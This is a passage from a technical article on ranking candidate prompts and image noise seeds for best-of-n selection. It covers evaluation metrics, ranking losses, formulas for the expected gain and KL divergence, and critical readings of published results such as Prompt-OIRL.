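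The right reward depends on the goal. Using q itself, with β chosen to reach a given KL divergence, gives the highest average success rate at that divergence. The log-probability is the right reward for sampling from the inputs that lead to success, for example to show a user several different images that are all likely to be good. Plain best-of-n gives the same result with either reward.

### A high AUROC without any gain

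Suppose half the questions in a test set are easy and half are hard. A model answers the easy questions correctly 90% of the time and the hard ones 10% of the time, averaged over each question's wordings. A classifier that outputs only these averages gives 0.9 to every wording of an easy question and 0.1 to every wording of a hard one.

Nine in ten successes come from easy questions, and nine in ten failures from hard ones. A random success therefore outscores a random failure in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of pairs. In another 18%, both runs come from equally hard questions and the scores tie, which the AUROC (also called AUC) counts as half. This gives

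pooled AUROC = 0.81 + 0.18/2 = 0.90

All wordings of any single question get the same score, so the within-item AUROC is 0.5. Selection among them is therefore arbitrary, and the overall success rate stays at 50%.

Suppose every question has eight better and eight worse wordings. On easy questions, the better wordings always succeed and the worse ones succeed 80% of the time. On hard questions, the better wordings succeed 20% of the time and the worse ones never succeed. A second classifier's score depends only on whether a wording is better or worse, not on the question's difficulty. It gives the better wordings 0.6 and the worse ones 0.4, which are their average success rates over all questions. Both classifiers are perfectly calibrated in the pooled data.

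| Measure | Knows only difficulty | Knows only wording |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled AUROC | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Cross-entropy loss | 0.325 | 0.673 |
| Within-item AUROC | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Success rate after selection | 50% | 60% |

Someone who compared only the pooled AUROC and the loss would choose the classifier that is useless for selection. The other classifier achieves the largest possible gain, although its loss is barely better than the 0.693 from always predicting 0.5. Its within-item AUROC of 0.78 is also the highest possible here, because wordings with equal success rates still produce both successes and failures.

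*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives a real case with the same numbers. An AI agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each, and solved one nine times and the other once. A predictor that used only each task's failure rate had a pooled AUROC of 0.900 and a within-task AUROC of 0.500. On a set of 80,036 runs, such a predictor had a pooled AUROC of 0.945.

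Comparisons within a task can have very little weight in Bulut's formula for the pooled AUROC. In a collection of 500 tasks with ten attempts each, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that only about 0.07% of the success–failure pairs came from the same task. Bulut uses 192,315 answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to show how well difficulty alone can predict whether an answer is correct. Scoring each answer by the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem gave an AUROC of 0.873, without using the text of the question or the answer.

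Measures of probability quality have the same weakness. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared two predictors on 6,727 agent runs, one based on a task's other runs and one based on the record of the current run. They used log loss (also called cross-entropy loss) and the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Lower is better on both measures.

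| Predictor | Pooled AUROC | Brier score | Log loss | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other runs of the task | 0.894 | 0.103 | 0.350 | 0.5 |
| Current run only | 0.726 | 0.211 | 0.606 | 0.587 |

The predictor that cannot distinguish runs of the same task scores better on every pooled measure. Each task's wording stayed the same across runs, so this result shows a problem with the measures but not how well a classifier can rank wordings.

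Evaluations of input rankers should therefore report the within-item AUROC, averaged over the items that have both successes and failures. In this average, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues weight each task by its number of success–failure pairs, which gives more influence to tasks with mixed results. Zhou and colleagues weight all questions equally, which fits better if users are equally likely to ask any of them.

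The most direct measure is the success rate of the top-ranked candidate at the n that users will use. The evaluation should compare it with those of a random candidate, the best fixed wording and the best candidate for each item. The within-item AUROC can't replace this comparison because it covers all candidates, while selection depends mostly on those at the top. Gui and colleagues point out that with n = 64, about half of the selected candidates come from the top 1% of scores. If a system also uses the scores as probabilities, the evaluation should check calibration separately on the selected candidates.

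### Learning from pairs

Most reward models for language models learn from comparisons. A person sees two responses to a prompt and picks the better one. The *Bradley–Terry model* gives each response a reward r and assumes that

P(response 1 preferred) = sigmoid(r₁ − r₂)

The predicted preference between two responses depends only on the difference between their rewards. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the comparisons cannot determine the rewards' absolute level. The rewards rank the responses but don't show whether the best one is acceptable. A success classifier's scores have an absolute level because its labels record whether each output succeeded. If the classifier is calibrated, a top score of 0.15 means that even the best wording will probably fail.

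Rho and Lee add this missing level to pairwise data by letting annotators reject all the responses. The reward in their model is the log-odds of choosing a response over rejecting everything, so a positive reward means an annotator is more likely to accept the response than reject it.

Best-of-n does not need an absolute reward level. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only has to preserve the order of the true rewards, and that learning calibrated probabilities may be harder. They show that an ordinary classifier can also learn this order if it treats the two responses in a comparison as separate examples, one labelled a win and the other a loss.

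An input ranker can use the opposite approach and replace cross-entropy on single runs with a *ranking loss* on pairs. For two wordings of the same question, one that succeeded and one that failed, the loss is

−ln(sigmoid(z_success − z_failure))

A classifier that gives both wordings the same score has a loss of ln(2), or about 0.693, no matter how well it predicts difficulty. It can lower the loss only by learning how the wordings differ.

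This loss also leads to the correct order when each label comes from a single run. Suppose two wordings succeed 80% and 60% of the time, and in one run of each, exactly one succeeds. The better wording is the successful one with probability

(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.727

The difference between their log-odds is 1.386 − 0.405 = 0.981, and sigmoid(0.981) is also 0.727. With enough data, a flexible model therefore learns the log-odds of success plus an unknown constant for each question. It can rank wordings but cannot estimate their success probabilities without further calibration.

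The pairs should come from the same item, because pairs from different questions would again mostly teach the classifier about difficulty. Sun, Shen and Ton recommend also comparing responses to different prompts, because the quality differences tend to be larger and people then make fewer mistakes in choosing the better response, but this advantage disappears when an answer key provides the labels.

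The main disadvantage of same-item pairs is that they waste data, because a question whose runs all succeed or all fail provides no pairs. In the five collections that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, only 22% to 41% of the combinations of model and task had both outcomes. This may be one reason training on pairs worked less well for Prompt-OIRL. A developer could combine the two losses, using cross-entropy to learn from every run and the ranking loss to give more weight to differences between wordings.

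## How candidates are produced and how much best-of-n can gain

A ranker can only choose from the candidates in its pool, so the gain depends on the pool as well as the classifier. Even a mediocre classifier can help if the candidates differ a lot.

### Ways to make candidates

The simplest source of candidates is a fixed list of *templates*, which are instructions with a gap for the question. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) used a public collection with 4 to 15 human-written templates per dataset. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 12 templates for multiple-choice tests. These 12 differ in the wording of the instruction, in whether the options have letters or numbers, and in how they ask for the answer. The classifier can learn about every template in a fixed list, but the number of candidates can't exceed the length of the list.

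A language model can also produce an unlimited supply of candidates by paraphrasing the input on the spot, but the paraphrases may work worse than the original. In *Monotonic Paraphrasing Improves Generalization of Language Model Prompting*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) had Mistral-7B paraphrase task instructions and then do the tasks using the paraphrases. On CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, its accuracy was 61.8% with the original instructions and 39.5% with the paraphrases. On a news-sorting task, the paraphrases raised accuracy from 67.7% to 71.6%.

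The paper's own method favours paraphrases to which the generator, the model that will do the task, assigns high probability. It picks each word by a weighted sum of two log-probabilities, one from a model instructed to paraphrase and one from the generator. This brought the CoLA score back up to 64.0%. In its simplest form the method returns a single paraphrase, so producing 16 different ones for a ranker would require adding some randomness.

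Candidates can be produced by making small edits to a prompt, one thing at a time. Chakraborty, Kulkarni and Li (2023), in *Zero-shot Approach to Overcome Perturbation Sensitivity of Prompts*, made prompts for judging whether a review is positive. They put the prompt before or after the review, joined the two with "because" or "so", and replaced single words with others that a language model predicted in their place. They ranked the prompts without labelled reviews, reasoning that a good prompt should reverse the verdict when "great" in the review is changed to "terrible" and keep it when "great" is changed to "excellent".

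Adding typos or similar damage to an input is a poor way to produce candidates because it mostly makes the model perform worse. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), simulated keyboard errors lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.4 in thinking mode by 14.7 points on average. Romanou and colleagues found that word-level changes made models fail almost completely on HumanEval programming tasks because the models copied the altered words into their code.

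For images, each candidate is a new draw of random numbers, which the software produces from an integer called the *seed*. Zha (2025), in *Determinism of Randomness*, notes that changing only the seed can greatly alter how well a picture follows the prompt, how it is composed and how good it looks. In Zha's analysis, most small changes to an existing draw leave the meaning of the picture almost the same, so a slightly altered copy adds little to the pool compared with a new draw.

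Some work on seeds solves a different problem. *Boosting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Core Token Attention-Based Seed Selection* (2026) searches a large pool for seeds that consistently give good pictures, much like looking for one good template. *Seed Selection for Human-Oriented Image Reconstruction via Guided Diffusion* (2025) runs the first refinement steps for each seed and chooses from the unfinished results, so it has to do part of the generation for every candidate, which an input ranker avoids.

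### Keeping the task the same

Every candidate must ask for the same thing as the original. If a paraphrase of the egg question has the farmer sell a dozen eggs and keep the rest, nearly all the words are the same, but the right answer changes from 72 to 12.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) lists what prompt variants must hold constant: the task or rubric, the test content, the answer format, the reasoning level and the scoring method. By that standard, templates that switch from letters to numbers are not equivalent. A user who only wants the right answer can let the format vary, provided the grader handles every format equally well.

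Even published templates can break the rule. Sadrieh removed some that turned a sentence-completion task into topic classification. In another template, the model had to name the kind of answer needed for the question "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" The expected reply was "other location", which a model cannot guess without the dataset's list of categories.

Automatic similarity scores detect only some of these problems. The rewritten prompts in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) had an average similarity of 0.93, where people often treat 0.80 as high, and human raters scored their equivalence at 76 out of 100. Liu and colleagues' CoLA paraphrases also scored high, at about 89 out of 100 on a measure that compares words in context, but they still lowered Mistral-7B's performance by 22 points. A similarity score would probably also miss the swapped dozen.

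Checking each rewrite separately is safer. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote 285 prompts without answering them, and the study dropped any rewrite that either of two judges objected to, leaving 262. The ban on answering matters because a paraphraser that works out part of the egg problem would add its own reasoning, right or wrong, to the prompt.

In open-ended tasks, it is harder to tell whether two prompts make the same request. *AlienBench* (2026) scores the novelty of creatures that models invent. Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 3.20 with the original prompt and 5.07 with a version stating that the creature "evolved" on its planet. With ten responses per wording, chance may explain part of the difference, but the new word may also have added an idea that the original prompt lacked. A ranker trained on such scores would learn to rank wordings that add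 content higher. With images, a ranker could also learn to favor wordings that change the request. "Some cats" is easier to draw correctly than "three cats", so the grader must compare the picture with the user's original request, not the rewritten prompt.

### How much results vary between equivalent inputs

Sadrieh's review cites older studies that found accuracy gaps of up to 76 points between prompt formats with the same meaning, and of 45 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat. The grading method may account for part of such gaps. Hua and colleagues tested Gemma-2 on the ARC-Challenge science questions with 12 prompt templates. The standard deviation of its accuracy across templates was 0.28 when they scored the model by the probabilities it gave to the answer options, and 0.005 when another language model judged its written answers.

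Changing the prompt often has little effect on a recent model's average score over many questions. The earlier figure of 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.5 under paraphrasing is one example. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) compared no special prompt, an expert persona and a fixed format on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test, and found no significant difference for any of eight models. The strongest models scored 97% to 99%, so a better prompt could add at most one to three points.

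But a steady average can hide large differences on individual questions, which Sadrieh measures with the *interaction fraction*:

1 − (gap between best and worst template over the whole dataset) / (average gap between best and worst template on one question)

If two templates each solve half of the questions, but opposite halves, the fraction is 1. If the same template is best on every question and the same one worst, the fraction is 0, and a user could find the best template once and drop the classifier. The fraction averaged 54% across 11 datasets and four models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, with 15% on one dataset and over 70% on several others. Because the best and worst templates are chosen after the results are known, differences that no classifier could predict also raise the fraction.

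Hua and colleagues also had people check the answers to 50 questions from each of six datasets. One model answered each question under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were all right or all wrong. The share was 86% on ARC-Challenge but only 52% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. They take this as evidence that models are robust to wording. A ranker's choice of template could change the result only on the other 27% of questions. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) shows a similar pattern on the MATH-500 test, where paraphrasing lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by only 0.9 points but the mismatch rate was 9.7%.

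Larger models and longer reasoning do not reliably remove this sensitivity to rewording. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that watch a robot and grade its progress on a written instruction. Within each model family, the larger models tended to be more sensitive. Reasoning made GPT-5.1 more robust and Claude Sonnet 4.6 less so.

Averages across prompts can also mislead when comparing noise seeds for image models. *VisualPrompter* (2025) ran two image models with five seeds on over a thousand prompts and found almost the same average score for each seed. We would expect this if each seed suits some prompts and not others. *VisualPrompter* offers another explanation, that seeds mainly affect layout and have little effect on whether the image contains what the prompt asks for. If so, ranking seeds would barely improve content scores but could still improve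 composition.

### A formula for the gain

Three numbers roughly determine the gain from best-of-n selection. For a given item, let q be the true success probability of a randomly drawn candidate, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, called the *spread* of the candidates. Let s be the classifier score, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for that item, and let ρ be the correlation between s and q.

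If s and q follow a joint normal distribution, the average q of candidates with a given score lies on a straight line:

E[q | s] = μ + ρσs

The slope is ρσ because the best-fitting line has a slope equal to the covariance of s and q, which is ρσ, divided by the variance of s, which is 1. Now draw n candidates independently and keep the one with the highest score. Its score is the largest of n standard normal values; call the average of this maximum m(n). The losing candidates' scores give no further information about the winner's q, so the winner's average success probability is μ + ρσ·m(n). Compared with a random candidate, then,

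gain = ρ × σ × m(n)

Suppose the wordings of a question succeed 50% of the time on average, with a spread of 0.10, and the scores correlate at 0.5 with the true probabilities.

| n | m(n) | Gain with ρ = 0.5 | Gain with a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.028 | 0.056 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.051 | 0.103 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.088 | 0.177 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.125 | 0.251 |

With 16 wordings, the success rate rises from 50% to 58.8%. A perfect score would double the gain and reach 67.7%.

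A classifier this useful can look almost worthless when tested on single runs, because most of the difference between single runs is luck. At a success rate of 50%, a single outcome has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the correlation between scores and outcomes is only 0.5 × 0.10/0.5 = 0.10. The within-item AUROC is about 0.56, and even a score that perfectly predicted each candidate's success rate would reach only about 0.61.

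The same luck also inflates the measured spread. Suppose a developer runs each wording ten times and takes the standard deviation of the resulting success rates. Chance adds a variance of about 0.24/10 = 0.024 to the true variance of 0.01, so the measured spread is √0.034, or 0.18, instead of 0.10. Putting 0.18 into the formula would nearly double the predicted gain. The developer should subtract the variance due to chance from the measured variance before using the formula.

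Hua and colleagues' human check gives a rough idea of real spreads. The agreement between templates was 0.81, where 1 means they always succeed or fail together, so differences between templates on the same question make up about 19% of the total variance in correctness. Since that total cannot exceed 0.25, the typical spread is at most √(0.19 × 0.25), or about 0.22. The models always chose the most probable next word, so each template's probability of success was either 0 or 1. With random sampling, these probabilities would probably be closer together.

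Spread also differs between items, and the overall gain depends on the average spread. If a quarter of the questions have a spread of 0.20 and the rest have none, best-of-16 with ρ = 0.5 gains 0.177 on the first group and nothing on the rest, for an average gain of 0.044.

### Where the formula goes wrong

The formula can overestimate the gain because it assumes a normal distribution, which has no upper limit, while probabilities cannot exceed 1. In the earlier egg example, four wordings succeed 80% of the time, eight 60% and four 40%, which is a spread of 0.14. For a perfect classifier score and n = 16, the formula predicts a gain of 0.25, which would bring the success rate to 85%. The true gain is 0.20, because no wording does better than 80%. The error grows when most candidates already succeed nearly every time.

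A theorem in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* limits how much selection can raise the average true reward. If the reward's tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the gain is at most σ√(2 × KL), where KL is the divergence of the selected candidates from the original ones. For σ = 0.10 and n = 4, 16 and 100, the limits are 0.113, 0.192 and 0.269. The gains with a perfect score in the table are within 10% of these limits, so another selection method could not do much better at the same divergence. Much larger gains would require candidates with a wider spread of rewards, or with a few exceptionally good ones among them.

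### Diminishing returns and near-duplicates

The first few candidates bring most of the gain. In the example with ρ = 0.5, going from one candidate to two adds 0.028, while going from 100 to 200 adds only 0.012. With 1,000 candidates, the total gain would be only 0.162. For large n, the expected maximum grows roughly as √(2 ln n), because each new maximum has to exceed the last and higher values quickly become rarer.

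Improving the classifier often helps more than adding candidates. A perfect score gains as much from four candidates as a score with correlation ρ = 0.5 gains from about 32. To match a perfect score on 16 candidates, the weaker classifier would need close to 3,000. These figures also assume that the correlation holds among the highest scores, where a classifier may be less accurate than it is on ordinary candidates.

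The formula counts only independent candidates, so duplicates do not increase the gain. If a paraphraser returns 16 texts but only four are distinct, each repeated four times, the gain is 0.051, the same as for best-of-4.

Near-duplicates are a milder case of the same problem. Suppose that any two candidates for an item have a correlation of r, both in their scores and in their true success probabilities. One can think of each candidate's quality as a part that it shares with the others plus a part of its own. The shared part raises or lowers all candidates equally and cannot affect the choice. Only the candidate's own part matters, and its standard deviation is √(1 − r) times the total. If the classifier detects both parts equally well, the gain becomes

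ρ × σ × √(1 − r) × m(n)

With r = 0.75, the gain is half as large. Sixteen such candidates gain 0.044, which is less than the gain from four independent ones. An r this high can easily occur when a paraphraser makes only small changes. Larger changes increase the spread but are more likely to change the task or lower the average success rate, as in the CoLA test. Fresh noise avoids this trade-off because the draws are independent and all come from the noise distribution the image model was trained with.

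### How far selection moves the inputs

The formula given earlier for the KL divergence of best-of-n follows from the ranks. A random candidate is equally likely to have any rank u between 0 and 1, while the rank of the winner of n independent draws has density n uⁿ⁻¹, as before. The divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of the two densities, taken over winners:

KL = average of ln(n uⁿ⁻¹) = ln(n) + (n − 1) × average of ln(u)

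For a single draw, −ln(u) follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. The winner has the smallest of n such values, which averages 1/n. Substituting −1/n for the average of ln(u) gives

KL = ln(n) − (n − 1)/n

For n = 4 this is 0.64 nats, compared with 1.84 for n = 16 and 3.62 for n = 100.

The result is exact when the scores vary continuously and no two different candidates tie, and is otherwise an upper bound. For example, if a classifier gives every wording the same score and breaks ties at random, selection does not change the distribution.

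Beirami and colleagues also bound the formula's error when all scores differ. If no candidate has a probability above δ, the true divergence is at most 2n(n − 1)δ below the formula's value. For 16 independent draws from paraphrases that each have a probability of at most one in a million, the error is under 0.0005 nats. For 16 independent draws from six equally likely templates, the bound is too loose to be useful, but the divergence can be calculated directly and is 1.57 nats, compared with 1.84 from the formula.

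The bound requires independent draws, but people with a fixed list often score every entry once instead. Someone who does this with the six templates will always find the highest-scoring one, so the divergence from a random template is ln(6) = 1.79 nats, while the formula with n = 6 gives only 0.96. In general, when someone scores a whole list, the divergence is the logarithm of its length.

Soft best-of-n picks one of the n draws at random, with weights e^(βr) for a reward r. It moves the distribution less than ordinary best-of-n does. In *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) scale the reward from 0 to 1 by rank and prove that the divergence is at most ln(n/(1 + (n − 1)e^(−β))). For n = 16 and β = 1, this bound is 0.90 nats. As β grows, soft best-of-n approaches ordinary best-of-n and the bound rises to ln(16) = 2.77, which is looser than the 1.84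 above.

### From inputs to outputs

Passing two distributions through the same process, even a random one, cannot increase the KL divergence between them. This is the *data-processing inequality*, and it means the outputs move by no more than the inputs.

The proof is short. Consider pairs of a candidate c and an output y, once with a random candidate and once with a selected one. One can split the divergence between the two distributions of pairs in two ways:

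KL(pairs) = KL(c) + average KL(y given c)

KL(pairs) = KL(y) + average KL(c given y)

In the first line, the last term is zero, because the generator treats a given candidate the same way whether someone selected it or drew it at random. The divergence of the pairs therefore equals that of the candidates. In the second line, the last term cannot be negative, so KL(y) is at most KL(c). For independent draws, this gives

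KL(outputs) ≤ KL(inputs) ≤ ln(n) − (n − 1)/n

The argument requires that the generator sees only the chosen candidate and not, for example, its score.

The distribution of outputs often shifts much less than the distribution of inputs. Suppose half of all wordings succeed 60% of the time and half 40%, and a perfect classifier picks the better of two random wordings. The distribution of inputs shifts by 0.131 nats, as in the first KL example, but the success rate rises only from 50% to 55%, a shift in outcomes of 0.005 nats. With images, if different noise always gives a different picture, the distribution of pictures shifts exactly as far as the distribution of noise. The distribution of what the pictures show may still shift less, because many different pictures can show the same thing.

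### The starting point is a random candidate

The gain and the divergence compare the selected candidate with a random one from the same pool. This comparison suits image noise, because without a ranker the user would get a random draw. It can be misleading for paraphrases, because the user would otherwise have sent the original prompt.

Suppose the original wording succeeds 60% of the time and its paraphrases average 50%, with the same spread and classifier as before. Best-of-16 raises the paraphrases' success rate to 58.8%, which is still slightly worse than sending the original. With n = 1, the formula gives a divergence of zero, but switching from the original to a paraphrase has already shifted the outcomes by 0.02 nats. The bound doesn't limit this shift, so if the paraphrases change the language or style of the answer, the outputs can differ completely from the original's, even at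 n = 1.

Adding the original prompt to the pool helps only if the classifier scores it accurately. A classifier that ranks paraphrases well but was trained on few original prompts may score it too low. A developer testing a ranker on prompts should therefore compare its top-ranked candidate with both the original prompt and a random candidate, and keep the ranker only if that candidate beats both.

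## Measured gains in prompt choice and image generation

The apparent gain from an input ranker depends on the baseline. Sun and colleagues compared Prompt-OIRL with several baselines, so readers can separate the classifier's contribution from what a user could have achieved without it. They ran the tests in 2023, mostly on models far weaker than current ones.

### Prompt-OIRL on arithmetic questions

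The main experiments tested three language models (GPT-3.5-turbo, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and TigerBot-13B-Chat) on three collections of arithmetic word problems (GSM8K, SVAMP and MAWPS), giving nine combinations. In each combination, the model answered the questions with each of six published prompts. The shortest prompt was "The answer is:". The others asked for step-by-step reasoning, a breakdown into sub-questions, or a discussion among imagined experts.

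Sun and colleagues built the classifier with XGBoost, a software library for boosted trees, and trained it on 6,000 to 15,000 questions per collection. They tested it on new questions, and it could also select prompts that were not in its training data. Some of the ten held-out prompts compare the problem to a puzzle, a maze or a building, and GPT-4 wrote 100 more in a similar style.

One GSM8K question shows why the best prompt might depend on the question. A customer buys five phones at $150 each, pays 2% interest on each, and spreads the cost over three months. With no added prompt, GPT-3.5 gave the right monthly payment of $255. With two of the step-by-step prompts, it calculated the $765 total but didn't divide it by three. But with only one answer per prompt, the difference could be luck.

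This table gives the success rates, averaged over the nine combinations.

| How the prompt is chosen | 1 training prompt | 5 training prompts | 6 training prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The language model's own confidence in its answers | 47.5% | 55.9% | 56.0% |
| Best single training prompt | 47.5% | 58.9% | 59.4% |
| Classifier, training prompts only | 47.5% | 63.0% | 63.9% |
| Classifier, training and held-out prompts | 59.0% | 64.1% | 64.6% |

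Sun and colleagues report relative gains. Their 24.3% gain with one training prompt is a rise from 47.5% to 59.0%, or 11.5 percentage points. With five training prompts, the 8.8% gain over the best single prompt is 5.2 points. Adding the held-out prompts accounts for only about one of those points, a relative gain of 1.8%.

The 24.3% gain is poor evidence that ranking helps. With one training prompt, the baseline can use only that prompt, while Prompt-OIRL can also use the held-out ones. The classifier also cannot learn how prompts differ, because the 1,536 numbers that represent the prompt are the same in every training row, and a decision tree can only split on numbers that vary. If the classifier works as described, it gives every prompt for a question the same score, so the choice is arbitrary. A better fixed prompt could explain the whole gain, since the best of the ten held-out prompts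 in each combination averages 60.0%, slightly more than Prompt-OIRL's 59.0%.

With six training prompts, the 47.5% in the first column is the average over all six, so it is also the success rate of picking one at random. Always using the best single prompt adds 11.9 points, and letting the classifier choose among the six for each question adds another 4.5. Nearly three quarters of the improvement over a random prompt therefore needs no classifier. Choosing by the language model's own confidence did worse than the best single prompt, even though the model first had to answer each question with every prompt.

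Sun and colleagues also report an *oracle*, which picks a prompt that gave the right answer whenever one exists. With the six training prompts, it averages 85.1% over the nine combinations. The classifier closes about 18% of the gap between the best single prompt and this oracle. No real ranker could close the whole gap, because the oracle's choices are based on the results of each run, so its score includes lucky answers. If all six prompts had a 50% chance on some question and the runs were independent, the oracle would succeed 98% of the time, but any prompt chosen in advance would succeed only 50% of the time.

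### An unusually large gain, and almost none on GSM8K

Much of the average gain comes from a few combinations. In one test with GPT-3.5, the results were close to the oracle's. Some of the paper's tables label that test's dataset MAWPS and another labels it SVAMP, but the best prompt's success rate matches SVAMP.

| How the prompt is chosen | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Best single training prompt | 71.8% |
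| Nearest neighbour, six training prompts | 85.3% |
| Classifier, six training prompts | 85.5% |
| Oracle, six training prompts | 88.2% |
| Classifier, training and held-out prompts | 89.4% |

The classifier gains 13.7 points with the six training prompts, about a third of the total over all nine combinations. The nearest-neighbour method does equally well without any training. It reuses a prompt that worked on the most similar training question.

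Results this close to the oracle are surprising because part of the oracle's success is luck. Repeated questions could explain them. SVAMP originally had 1,000 problems, but Sun and colleagues list 19,690 examples for it. If their version repeats problems many times, the training data would also contain copies of test questions, and the classifier could have memorised which prompts worked on them. A test question's nearest neighbour would then often be its own copy.

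The classifier gained 17.7 points with training and held-out prompts together, but less when its training questions came from another dataset. Trained on the other of the two easier datasets, it reached 79.0%, 7.4 points more than the prompt that had worked best on its training questions. Trained on GSM8K, it reached 71.5%, a gain of 2.2 points. The gain would shrink with or without duplicates, because questions from another dataset are also less similar. A test of a prompt ranker should in any case remove duplicate and near-duplicate questions before splitting the data.

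The classifier could hardly predict success on GSM8K, whose questions need several steps of reasoning. The next table shows how often it correctly predicted whether an answer would be right, after training on five prompts. The self-criticism column shows how often the language model was right when it judged its own finished answer.

| Language model | Classifier | Self-criticism |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 72.6% | 20.5% |
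| TigerBot-13B | 64.6% | 63.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.6% | 66.2% |

The result for LLaMA-2 is weaker than it looks because this model rarely solves GSM8K questions. Even its best training prompt succeeds only 24.8% of the time, so always predicting failure would be correct in at least 75.2% of cases, more often than the classifier. For GPT-3.5, the classifier's predictions of success were correct 65.7% of the time, almost the same as its overall accuracy. This suggests that it predicted success for nearly every question-prompt pair, which doesn't help in choosing among prompts.

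Sun and colleagues attribute the trouble with the two weaker models to their low success rates, which leave few successes to learn from, and suggest rebalancing the training data. But GPT-3.5 solves about two thirds of the questions, so a lack of successes cannot explain the trouble with that model.

The gain on the easier questions persisted with a stronger generator. With GPT-4 on MAWPS, the best of six training prompts succeeded 93.0% of the time and the classifier's choices 97.6%, cutting errors by almost two thirds. Adding the held-out prompts lowered the classifier's result slightly, to 97.5%. The same doubt about repeated questions applies, because Sun and colleagues took both easier datasets from similar collections and their classifiers did much better on both than on GSM8K.

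The case for Prompt-OIRL is stronger on resource use than on accuracy. Besides the GPT-3.5 prices given earlier, Sun and colleagues measured the resources used per question on the two other models. The LLaMA-2 figures are computing time on an A4000 graphics card, converted here from hours.

| Model and method | 1 prompt | 6 prompts | 110 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, self-criticism | 12 seconds | 70 seconds | 21 minutes |
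| LLaMA-2, Prompt-OIRL | 5 seconds | 5 seconds | 5 seconds |
| TigerBot, self-criticism | $0.00082 | $0.00492 | $0.09029 |
| TigerBot, Prompt-OIRL | $0.00034 | $0.00035 | $0.00056 |

However, using the best single prompt takes no more computation than Prompt-OIRL, since both generate one answer and only Prompt-OIRL requires scoring. On GSM8K, where the classifier could not distinguish good prompts from bad ones, a user would lose little by always sending the best single prompt.

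### Predicting picture scores from noise

Kim and Mills tested the same idea on images in 2026. Their predictors are regression models, not classifiers, and estimate the score a *preference metric* would give the finished picture. A preference metric is a neural network trained on people's judgements to predict how much they would like a picture for a given prompt. Kim and Mills trained each predictor to imitate one of two such metrics, HPSv2 or PickScore.

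For each of four image models, Kim and Mills took 5,000 prompts, drew 20 noise samples per prompt, and generated and scored all 100,000 pictures. They split the prompts into 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. The training objective combines the average error of the predicted scores and a ranking loss computed within each prompt.

The three predictor designs differ in how they combine the prompt and the noise. CA-I runs the first part of the image model and uses its attention map, a table of how strongly each patch of noise is linked to each word of the prompt. CA-E computes a similar map in a small separate network. EnCat compresses the noise and the prompt into separate lists of numbers, joins the lists and passes them to another small network.

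The main test used 3,200 prompts, with 100 noise samples for each. The baseline is an image generated from randomly chosen noise. These are the average HPSv2 scores for predictors trained to predict HPSv2.

| Image model | Random noise | CA-I | CA-E | EnCat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunyuan-DiT | 0.3146 | 0.3157 | 0.3165 | 0.3162 |
| DreamShaper | 0.3461 | 0.3456 | 0.3467 | 0.3464 |
| SDXL | 0.2869 | 0.2865 | 0.2871 | 0.2888 |
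| PixArt-Σ | 0.3010 | 0.2994 | 0.3041 | 0.3049 |

CA-E and EnCat beat random noise on all four models, which suggests they pick up something useful. CA-I beat it on only one. All the gains are small compared with the differences between image models. Switching from SDXL to DreamShaper, a retrained version of SDXL, raises the average score by 0.059, and choosing DreamShaper's noise with EnCat raises it by another 0.0003.

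The results with PickScore are less consistent. On 100 other prompts, all three predictors raised the average PickScore for three of the image models but lowered it for PixArt-Σ. With so few prompts, many of these differences could be due to chance.

### Accurate predictions with little gain

EnCat's gain on DreamShaper was tiny, even though it seemed to predict scores very well. The rank correlation between its predicted scores and the real HPSv2 scores was 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

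| Predictor on DreamShaper | Rank correlation | NDCG@5 | Change in HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CA-I | 0.16 | 0.626 | −0.0005 |
| CA-E | 0.68 | 0.640 | +0.0006 |
| EnCat | 0.73 | 0.647 | +0.0003 |

The study's supplement describes the rank correlation as global, covering all validation images at once. Like the pooled AUROC, it can therefore be high even if the predictor cannot rank the noise samples for a given prompt.

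*NDCG@5* measures ranking within each prompt. It compares the predictor's top five noise samples with the five that actually scored best, giving more weight to the top positions. A perfect ranking gets 1, but a random one gets well above 0. If the 20 pictures for a prompt had grades from 0 to 19 and the measure used these directly, a random order would average about 0.54. On that scale, the predictors' values of 0.63 to 0.65 are a modest improvement on guessing. CA-I's value is close to the others, but it failed to raise the score.

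Another test in the supplement shows how weakly pooled correlation and NDCG@5 are related. An EnCat predictor for SDXL had a pooled correlation of just 0.01 with PickScore, but its NDCG@5 was 0.628, about the same as for the predictors with high correlations.

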